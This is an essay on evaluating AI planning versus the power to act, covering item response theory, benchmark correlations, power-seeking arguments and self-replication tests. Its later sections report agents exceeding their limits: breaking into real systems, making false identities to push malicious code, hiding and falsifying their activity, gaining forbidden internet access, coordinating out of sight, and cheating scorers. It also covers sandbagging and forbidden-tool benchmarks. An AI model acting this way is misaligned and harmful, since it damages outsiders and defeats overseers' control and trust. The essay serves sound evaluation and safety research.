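Repeating a failed test reduces uncertainty only about the setup being tested. If a model fails all n independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its true success rate in that setup is below about 3/n, or 3% after 100 failures. This bound doesn't apply to a setup with better memory. It is also weak evidence that the model lacks the ability if the model is failing on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

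The restriction on S is necessary because a harness that already contains the solution would give any model a perfect score. Chollet's rule against custom-made harnesses is one way to apply this restriction. Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities may prefer a looser rule, since a criminal has no reason to avoid custom software. They would then be measuring what the model and a skilled helper can do together, and should describe the result that way.

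When evaluators try many setups, the best score may come from luck or from a setup that fits the test too closely. Lehmann and Vahdati measured both effects. They had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 and revise them twice after seeing the results on five games. The revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 on twenty others, which could be chance. When they ran one finished harness ten times on the same twenty games, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 points. ARC Prize publishes single runs, so differences of a few points between models in its results may mean little.

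Elicitation can also change the model itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open model, one graphics card and no internet access. Its agents test guesses about each game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files. Frieder credits a combination of many choices, including further training on records of earlier agents' behaviour. Because so much changed at once, the score is good evidence of what someone can build from the model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one tool.

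Low scores still have some value despite these difficulties. A failure is more convincing if the evaluators tried several strong setups, tuned them on separate tasks, and found that further effort no longer raised the score. They should also publish what they tried, so that others can look for a setup they missed.

### What a score without tools measures

This leaves some doubt about whether a score without tools measures planning or only planning under a handicap. Kittle's point about general abilities applies here, since a claim about ability always assumes some circumstances. Planning from memory is a real but narrower skill, and someone who lacks it may still be able to plan a wedding with a notebook. Most people would say that this person can plan a wedding.

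The Standard harness tests something like the narrower skill. It is useful for comparing models from different companies, and it shows how well a model decides what to write down. It probably understates models' general planning ability, because it removes a kind of memory they normally have. An evaluator who wants to separate planning from the power to act has no reason to remove this memory, since it helps the model think but can't change anything outside the test.

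A code interpreter is harder to classify as part of planning ability or the power to act, even on a sealed machine. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own programs. For a maze game with moving guards, the model wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. Ordinary software then did part of the search for a good route, much as it does in a conventional planner. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no interpreter. That description is right for a comparison with people. The combined result is more relevant to an evaluator who wants to know how good a plan someone could get from the model, because anyone who misuses the model can give it an interpreter too.

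## Inferring separate abilities from patterns of scores

Giving one model a correct plan or a new tool shows where that model gains or loses points. Scores from many models can provide evidence of whether planning and acting are separate abilities. If they are, some models should be better at planning and others at acting. "Acting" here means skill at carrying out a plan with a given set of tools, which is only part of the power to act.

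### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to estimate abilities from right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, each test-taker has one ability, θ, and each question has one difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A test-taker whose ability (θ) equals a question's difficulty (b) has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 88% if ability exceeds difficulty by 2, and 12% if it falls short by 2. Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit the pattern of answers.

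If scores depend on only one ability, a task that is harder than another for one model must be harder for every model. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of planning questions and 40% of acting tasks, while model B does the reverse. The acting tasks are harder than the planning questions for A but easier for B, so no single scale of difficulty fits both models. A statistician would then add a second ability to the analysis and decide how the two combine.

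In the compensatory version, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in the other:

p = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

The weights a₁ and a₂ describe how much the question relies on each ability, and d is its difficulty. In the noncompensatory version, the test-taker needs both abilities, so the separate probabilities multiply:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of planning a delivery correctly and a 0.5 chance of carrying it out. The table shows what the model would gain from improving each ability.

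| | Planning | Acting | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Perfect planning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Slightly better acting | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Much better acting | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Even perfect planning would raise the model's chance of success only from 0.45 to 0.5, because its chance of acting successfully is 0.5. In the compensatory version, a planning probability of 0.9 means that the model's planning ability is about 2.2 logits above the planning difficulty, and an acting probability of 0.5 means that its acting ability equals the acting difficulty. If both weights are 1 and d = b₁ + b₂, the two differences add up to about 2.2, and the model's chance of success is 0.9 instead of 0.45.

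### Two abilities within planning

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* applies these formulas to ACPBench Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about formal planning puzzles, with 130 questions of each of eight kinds. One kind asks for every action possible in the current state, another for the first impossible step in a plan, and another for a fact that can never become true.

The researchers tested 11 models from three families (Qwen, Gemma and Granite). Each model answered both directly and after step-by-step reasoning, and most also answered using files as a scratchpad. Each combination of model and method counted as a separate test-taker, for a total of about 30. The table compares four of the formulas the researchers fitted to the answers.

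| Version | Parameters | AIC (lower is better) | Correct predictions of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1,089 | 21,245 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, compensatory | 2,178 | 23,033 | 84.7% |
| Two abilities, noncompensatory | 2,178 | 20,978 | 86.1% |
| Four abilities, noncompensatory | 4,356 | 24,773 | 86.3% |

AIC, a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, favours the version with two abilities that can't replace each other, and the researchers adopt that version. A version with four abilities predicts unseen answers slightly better but uses twice as many parameters.

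The study provides only weak evidence against the compensatory version, in which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. The study's formula for this version has no weights, so its predictions depend only on the sum of the two abilities. That makes it the one-ability version with unnecessary parameters, and its poor result doesn't rule out compensation. A fair test would give each question its own weights for the two abilities.

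The study also reports a stricter measure, BIC, which favours two abilities as well. If k is the number of parameters, L is the likelihood of the data and n is the sample size, then

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

The published values imply that n is 9, although the study has about 30 test-takers and 31,000 answers. With any n of 10 or more, BIC would favour one ability. Predictions of unseen answers are better evidence for a second ability, but adding one improves them by only 1.4 percentage points.

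The two abilities are operational reasoning and structural enumeration. Operational reasoning means checking which actions are possible and what they change. Structural enumeration means working out which states an agent could ever reach and what every route to the goal must include. Larger models were much better at operational reasoning, with a coefficient of 4.34 for the logarithm of model size, compared with 0.07 for structural enumeration. Step-by-step reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39.

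An experiment with Qwen3.5-27B supports this division. Giving the model a correct list of reachable states raised its accuracy on questions about reachable facts from 56.9% to 70.0%. When it had to produce the list itself by writing a program for a code interpreter, its accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the puzzle wrongly or searched it badly.

The study gives moderate evidence that planning is not a single ability. It doesn't show that planning and acting are separate, because both of the abilities it identifies are parts of planning. The models only give written answers to questions about imaginary puzzles and never have to carry out a plan.

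The models were also small, with at most 27 billion weights, and the study included none of the leading proprietary models. The models answered only about 3% of one kind of question correctly, which leaves little room to detect differences between them. Corrêa and colleagues found that leading models solve far harder puzzles, so structural enumeration may improve in larger models or with different training.

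### A general factor and a smaller agentic one

Tests on a wider range of subjects can show whether the ability to act is separate from other skills. Researchers often study the results with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. Each sum is called a component.

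*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models this way. One component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. But the tests covered subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and none required a model to work as an agent, so a separate acting ability could not have appeared in these data.

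The research group Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks, including agentic tests, into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component accounts for about half the variation in the underlying data. All its listed weights are positive, so a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

The next component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score highly on it if they do well on agentic tests, such as office work and operating a computer, relative to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore nicknamed it "Claudiness" and took it as a sign of Anthropic's priorities.

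This component is the closest thing in these data to a separate measure of the ability to act, but it is a poor one. The agentic tests also require planning, and they differ from the other tests in subject matter as well as in the need to act. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on similar results.

### Predicting agents' scores from other tests

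Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from its scores on ordinary tests, using a formula fitted to agents weaker than GPT-3.5. Programming scores mattered most. The result suggests that acting is not largely independent of other abilities, since tests without tools should then predict agents' results badly.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to forecast the performance of models that did not yet exist. Their main method has two steps:

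1. It predicts a future model's Elo rating from its release date by fitting a straight line. The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.
2. It predicts an agent benchmark score from that rating by fitting an S-shaped curve.

On past data, the method's predictions for leading models were typically off by 9.5 percentage points. This check used 38 models and six tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, so it didn't establish how well the method predicts agents' performance.

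Pimpale and colleagues then applied it to SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in real software. They forecast a success rate of 54% by January 2026 for agents in a simple scaffold and 87% for those with the best elicitation. A conversation rating can't explain that gap, because the same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. A general score therefore can't predict how much a better scaffold would add, though it may predict how well a model does in a familiar one.

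### What shared training hides

Two abilities can rise together without having anything else in common. Developers want models that both plan and act well, so they train them for both, and a larger budget pays for more of each kind of training. Suppose a model's planning score is P = g + u and its acting score is A = g + v. Here g is the effect of overall investment, while u and v are the effects of work on planning alone and acting alone. If g, u and v are independent, and u and v vary equally, then

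correlation between P and A = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(u))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. If the variance of g is four times that of u, the correlation is 0.8. Among models with the same g, the correlation is zero. In this example, work on planning alone does nothing for acting, even though the two scores are closely correlated across all models.

Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI warned that comparing models released years apart raises the correlation, because such models differ on almost any task.

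Model size can have the same effect. In the thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in many analyses is largely a stand-in for size. Kearns proposes a formula in which size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this formula removed the dominant factor and predicted unfamiliar tests better than a method based on principal components.

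Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for a general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. The agentic component is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

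Evaluators can use the correlation between planning and acting scores to judge whether planning will predict acting in the next model, whatever explains the correlation, as long as developers keep training for both. They can't use it to conclude that a model trained only to plan would also act well, or that removing a model's agent training would leave it unable to act.

### High index scores and real work

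Comparing models released at about the same time removes some of the effect of overall progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the software engineering version of the index, Fable led 167 to 164.

The same two models tied for the lead on realistic work. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Each model's score was the share of the requirements for an employee's work that its output met, and GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended tasks that required judgement.

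In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch AI's work tasks. None of these newer models, including the two that top the index, met the standard for employees either.

These results show that a model can lead the index and still produce work below an employee's standard, but they don't show that the shortfall lies in acting, because the work tasks combine planning, finding information, using tools and judging results. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Its tools worked, but it had designed the experiment badly and misread the results. The October round also had only 11 tasks, so a few results could shift an average a lot.

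A better test would give many models of similar age and size the same tasks twice, once to plan and once to carry out, as Miró López-Feliu and colleagues did with four models. Researchers could then use item response theory to test whether two abilities predict unseen results better than one. The result would still describe models trained for both. To find out whether improving one ability improves the other, researchers would have to train some copies of a model only on acting and others only on planning, then test each copy on the ability it wasn't trained on. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but only the developers can do it with the leading proprietary ones.

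## How reasoning can obtain new powers to act

The comparisons so far assume that a system has only the tools an evaluator gave it. A system that plans well may use those tools to get others, so a list of its affordances can go out of date during a single run. This is the main difficulty in measuring planning ability separately from the power to act.

### Adding affordances until nothing new is left

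An evaluator can work out a system's reachable capabilities, which include what it could do with tools it obtains for itself, by repeating one step. Let F₀ be the affordances the system has at the start, and let G(F) be everything it could obtain by using F. Then

F₁ = F₀ ∪ G(F₀)

F₂ = F₁ ∪ G(F₁)

and so on, until a step adds nothing new. If F* is the final set, the reachable capabilities are B(F*), where B(F) again means everything the system could do with affordances F. This notation restates a definition that Sharkey and colleagues give in words.

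Suppose an office agent starts with only a web browser. It could use the browser to open a free email account, then use the email address to sign up for a trial of a service that rents out computers. On a rented computer, it could keep a program running after the company switches off the original agent. An inventory of its tools at the start of the run would list only the browser.

The notation assumes that affordances never run out. But an agent with £500 may be able to rent a server or hire a freelancer but not both, so F* can contain combinations that the agent could never have at once. It also treats "could obtain" as yes or no, although each attempt has some chance of failing.

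Suppose an agent needs four new affordances in a row and has a 30% chance of getting each one. Its chance of getting all four in one run is 0.3⁴, or 0.81%. In 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0081)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

An evaluator who watched only 20 runs would have an 85% chance of seeing no success. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how quickly the odds change as the agent improves.

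| Chance of success at each step | All four steps in one run | At least one success in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | 15% |
| 30% | 0.81% | 56% |
| 40% | 2.6% | 93% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 99.8% |

Real runs are rarely independent. If every run fails at the same identity check for the same reason, 100 runs are little better than one. If agents can share what they obtain, their chances are much higher than those in the table. When ten agents work separately, each with a 30% chance of passing each step, the chance that at least one completes all four steps is about 8%. If all ten attempt each step and one success lets them all move on, the chance is 89%.

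### The argument from question-answering systems

Researchers worried about this process long before language models could use tools. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI", a system that acts only by answering questions and so can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. The paper argues that an Oracle is still a considerable risk, because a capable one might manipulate those people or they might come to depend on it, but that it is safer than a system that is free to act.

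Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the argument from persuasion to other skills. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help a system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A system with only some of these skills could use them to gain the rest. For example, it might get money and hardware by hacking, or win supporters through social manipulation. In the notation above, one exceptional skill could make G(F₀) large enough to start the process.

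*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) offers an explanation of why a system would seek new powers to act. The paper considers systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Some of these systems would understand the world well enough to predict what they could do with more computing power, or what would happen if they tried to stop people from turning them off. Carlsmith hypothesizes that such systems would by default have an incentive to gain power, because power helps with almost any objective. An agent with a harmless task could therefore have the same reason to seek money or access as an agent with a harmful one.

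Carlsmith's definition also implies that a written plan reveals little about this danger. A system that can only answer questions may still qualify as an agentic planner if it chooses its answers to promote an objective. A system that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify unless it is using the plan to promote an objective of its own. A high score for written plans therefore doesn't establish that a system tends to seek power, and a system may have that tendency even without tools.

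Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as independent, but add that the two may become correlated in very capable systems. This is because thieves are more likely to steal the weights of a valuable system, and a more capable system is more likely to be able to copy itself out of its developer's control. Only self-copying requires the system to plan anything.

In their example, a dangerous system can reach the outside world only through a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it is capable enough, it may persuade the researchers to give it internet access, so its reachable capabilities are large even though its contextual capabilities are small. They conclude that testing for dangerous abilities becomes riskier as systems improve. They also suggest that software could require an agent to get human permission before it uses the internet, spends money, runs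 code or copies itself.

### Where the argument can fail

The assumption that more intelligence brings correspondingly more power is a weak point. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that most of the growth in brain size came before humans existed and brought no such gain in power. Davis suggests that a supercomputer might be more intelligent than people without being correspondingly more powerful, as an elephant is compared with a mouse. Carlsmith similarly concedes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or equipment might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

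These comparisons suggest that human power depends heavily on inherited knowledge and tools. Language models already learn much of that knowledge from their training text, so they are less comparable to an uneducated human. They still face physical limits. A plan can't make a factory deliver chips overnight or a cell culture grow in an hour, and an agent without a robot or a willing helper can't move a box. The argument that reasoning can obtain new affordances is strongest for those an agent can get entirely online, such as accounts, passwords and rented computers.

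What an agent can obtain also depends on how well other people protect it. If a bank's new identity check lowers the agent's chance of passing one of the four steps from 30% to 3%, the agent's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 runs falls from 56% to 8%. Defenders can use AI as well. This is why Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A model that finds more software faults than any human has a smaller advantage if the software's owners have already used the same model to repair them.

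A system must also have some reason to seek new affordances. Reachable capabilities describe what a system could do, and Sharkey and colleagues use a separate term, propensity, for what it tends to do. An evaluator concerned about misuse can mostly ignore propensity, since a criminal can tell the agent to get the access it needs. Propensity matters more when an agent acts without such an instruction.

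A model can plan to gain access without being able to get it. For example, it may write "create an account and rent a server" without accounting for the service's passport requirement. Evaluators should therefore give less weight to evidence that a model proposed or even attempted such a plan than to evidence that it obtained access. Failed attempts still help an evaluator learn which step stopped the agent and whether a better model would get past it.

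### Making tools and finding resources

Writing a program is the simplest way for an agent to get a new tool. Xia and colleagues (2025) built Live-SWE-agent, a software-repair agent that starts with little more than a command line and writes more tools as it works. It solved about three quarters of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark discussed earlier.

Tools of this kind make an agent more effective without giving it new permissions. A program the agent writes can open only the files and connections that the command line could already open, so an evaluator who grants a command line has in effect granted every tool the agent can build from it. The growth in AI-written tools that Stein observed is similar, since a model may write the code that connects to a bank, but someone still has to supply the password.

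To extend its power to act, an agent usually needs money, computing power or credentials that belong to somebody else. *RepliBench* (Black et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests many of the skills a model would need to copy itself and survive elsewhere. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers and keeping those copies running.

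The best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled with identity checks and with making copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of copying themselves.

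RepliBench tests the steps separately, so a good score on most of them doesn't show that a model can complete the whole sequence. The models tested also date from early 2025, and there is now evidence from much more capable agents outside simulated tasks.

### How agents reached real targets in 2026

During cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. The best-documented cases come from AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta has also disclosed that one of its models hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

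In all of these cases, an agent used the internet to attack someone outside the test, but the agents got internet access in different ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the access AISI deliberately gave its agents with the access Anthropic's agents had because of a misconfiguration. OpenAI's agents obtained access themselves.

| Organisation | Internet access | What the agents gained from there |
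|---|---|---|
| AISI | The testers granted it | Accounts under false identities; the most serious attempts failed |
| Anthropic | A mistake left it open | Entry to other organisations' systems and data |
| OpenAI | The agents obtained it | Entry to Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own research computers |

In the notation above, internet access was part of F₀ in the AISI and Anthropic cases, although Anthropic believed it wasn't. In the OpenAI case, internet access first appears in a later set. The agents in the first two cases therefore did not break out of anything to reach the internet, but they used it to seek further affordances.

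### Access that the testers granted

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These shares are poor estimates of how often such actions would recur, because most of them came from a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

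In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It created several false identities and pressed the maintainer through them to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them or their AI coding assistants to run harmful programs.

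None of the most serious attempts succeeded, and AISI found no resulting harm, although a few actions had limited effects outside the test. This supports the reply that defenders can break the chain. But the defence was often one alert person, and AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding. A maintainer who is tired or receives a hundred such requests a week may be easier to persuade.

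AISI attributes the actions to the agents' persistence in trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went beyond the task. Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. AISI can't yet establish when the agents understood that their targets were real.

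This is the closest of the 2026 cases to the early worry about Oracles, since the agent tried to gain power by working through people. But it had many more ways to do so than an Oracle has, because it could choose whom to contact, create new identities and try again after a refusal. AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access.

### Access that a mistake left open

Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models entered real systems without permission. The models were trying to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. According to their prompts, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

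- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, and stopped when it realised that they were real.
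- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The Mythos 5 incident shows this process step by step. The model needed an account before it could publish the package, and registering one seemed to require a phone number, which cost money. It tried and failed to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. Models in RepliBench had also struggled to pay for things and pass checks, but Mythos 5 found a free way to register and continued.

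A failure at one step therefore doesn't end the sequence if another route leads to the same affordance. A step with two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, succeeds 51% of the time. An evaluator who tests only whether a model can obtain money may miss that the model can often complete the sequence without it.

In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards whatever would let it continue.

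Models given the same tools behaved differently. In a simulated task with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This supports the argument that ability and access are not enough to predict what a system will do. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

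Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. This is reassuring about past runs, but it doesn't give the rate of such incidents among agents with internet access, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of that access to need a closer look. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these four incidents. Mythos 5 did disguise its activity in AISI's tests, which Anthropic's assessment did not cover, so a model's behavior in one set of runs is a poor guide to its behavior in another.

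### Access that the agents obtained

OpenAI's agents began with much less power to act. They worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. For some tasks, they could install software through a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used this one permission to gain many others.

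Agents first used the service to leave messages for each other, which nobody had intended. They then made the service relay their requests over its own internet connection. Online, they found credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had accidentally made public. Using these credentials and several previously unknown software flaws, they ran their own programs on Hugging Face's servers.

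An inventory like the one described earlier would probably have listed the software service as a harmless aid. The evaluator would have had to ask what else the service was connected to and who else could read what an agent left there.

Removing one of the new affordances did not stop the process for long. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed one known flaw and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI says it completed the rebuild on 8 July, and by that day agents had restored both the message board and the internet connection. If a defender removes an affordance but leaves the agent another way to obtain it, the agent's current set of affordances changes but F* does not.

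METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with help from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By sharing information, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. One agent coordinated much of the work and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board.

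Testing a single agent in a sandbox would have missed most of this. One agent's discovery became a starting point for hundreds of others, as in the invented example of ten agents. Agents also influenced each other's decisions. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

The agents were taking a difficult hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% came from those 198. The investigation found several reasons for joining the attack in the agents' written reasoning, most commonly to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring program. The attack did not improve their scores. Many already had the correct answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how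 they had found them.

OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is the best evidence so far for Carlsmith's hypothesis that an ordinary objective can lead a system to seek power. However, during an earlier training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, and training rewarded them for it. The agents may have been partly repeating this habit, with little calculation about the value of power.

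The evidence is unusually detailed, but it has gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, to analyse most of the records. Greenblatt (2026), a member of the team, also reports that agents had found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the sample, contained such false entries. All those the team saw were small and easy to notice, but a record of an agent's actions is less useful as evidence if the agent can alter it.

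The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios. OpenAI reports that they took full control of one server and obtained some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. It isolated the main model's weights, delayed training runs and restricted internet access. Axios reports that it also delayed the release of its Astra model.

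People had several chances to intervene earlier. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet use in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand their significance. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

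## Testing dangerous plans with simulated tools or human hands

Giving an agent real internet access during an evaluation also gives it a way to harm outsiders, as AISI's tests in July 2026 showed. Evaluators can learn more safely what a system would do with dangerous powers by giving an agent simulated tools and recording which ones it uses, or by asking a model for advice and having people carry it out in a controlled setting.

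### Tools that only pretend to work

A simulated tool has a name, a description and a request format, like a real one, but calling it changes nothing. The scaffold returns an invented result, such as "payment sent", and the run continues as if the payment had gone through.

In ToolEmu, a benchmark from 2023, a language model generates the results of an agent's tool calls. It can produce a plausible reply to almost any request, but the same request may get a different reply the next time, so two agents may not face the same test. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, where government bodies from several countries compared agents across nine languages. They replaced the generated replies with hand-coded tools, which behave consistently but can handle only requests that the programmer foresaw.

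Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, use simulated tools to test whether agents will do something forbidden when the permitted method fails. Their 5,874 tasks cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical security, and self-proliferation, which includes copying oneself and acquiring resources. In one of these tasks, the forbidden tool gets access to a system's logs by forcing a higher level of privilege. A trial of this kind runs as follows:

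1. The agent receives a job description, a list of tools and a set of rules. One tool gets the logs safely, and another gets them by force. The instructions explain that both would achieve the goal, forbid the second and describe the damage it would do.
2. The agent uses harmless look-up tools to collect the details that the safe tool requires.
3. It calls the safe tool, which always returns an error. The agent learns that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, so it has no reason to keep correcting its request.
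4. After 12 turns, or sooner if the agent gives up, a message arrives that adds pressure. For example, it may announce a deadline or a budget crisis.
5. Up to 11 more messages follow, each more urgent than the last, and the senders rise in rank from automated notifications to board members. The trial ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or completes the last round without calling it.

The propensity score is the share of trials in which the agent calls the forbidden tool at least once, averaged over the four fields. Under full pressure, the average across models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score, and without pressure it called the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of trials.

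The forbidden tool's name made a large difference. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the name revealed the harm and 59.3% when it sounded innocent, although the tool's description and the warnings about it were the same. The models also classified the forbidden tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, but still used them. As with the button-pressing models that Schmied and colleagues studied, correct judgements poorly predicted the models' actions.

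The length of the trial also raises the scores. Each trial has up to 13 rounds, counting the first one without pressure. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of giving in during each round, its chance of doing so at some point would be

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 49%

An agent that resists 95% of the time in any one round could therefore score near the average. Repeated rounds can't fully explain the scores, because Sehwag and colleagues found that many failures came immediately after the pressure began. But an agent that refuses to continue receives the next message, whereas an employee who refused might be able to end the matter by reporting it. The scores are better evidence of how models compare under sustained pressure than of how often they would misbehave at work.

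### Separating willingness from ability

PropensityBench measures a model's willingness to use a forbidden tool. The tool needs no inputs, so even a weak model can use it in a single call. It is a perfect substitute, in the sense used earlier, for a dangerous ability. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model could do the same harm with ordinary tools. Sehwag and colleagues found that a model's general capability was only weakly related to its propensity score, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

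The separation is incomplete because the safe tool needs inputs. A model that can't work out how to collect them may turn to the forbidden tool because it is easier to use. Sehwag and colleagues report each model's competence with the tools as a separate score, so readers can check for this.

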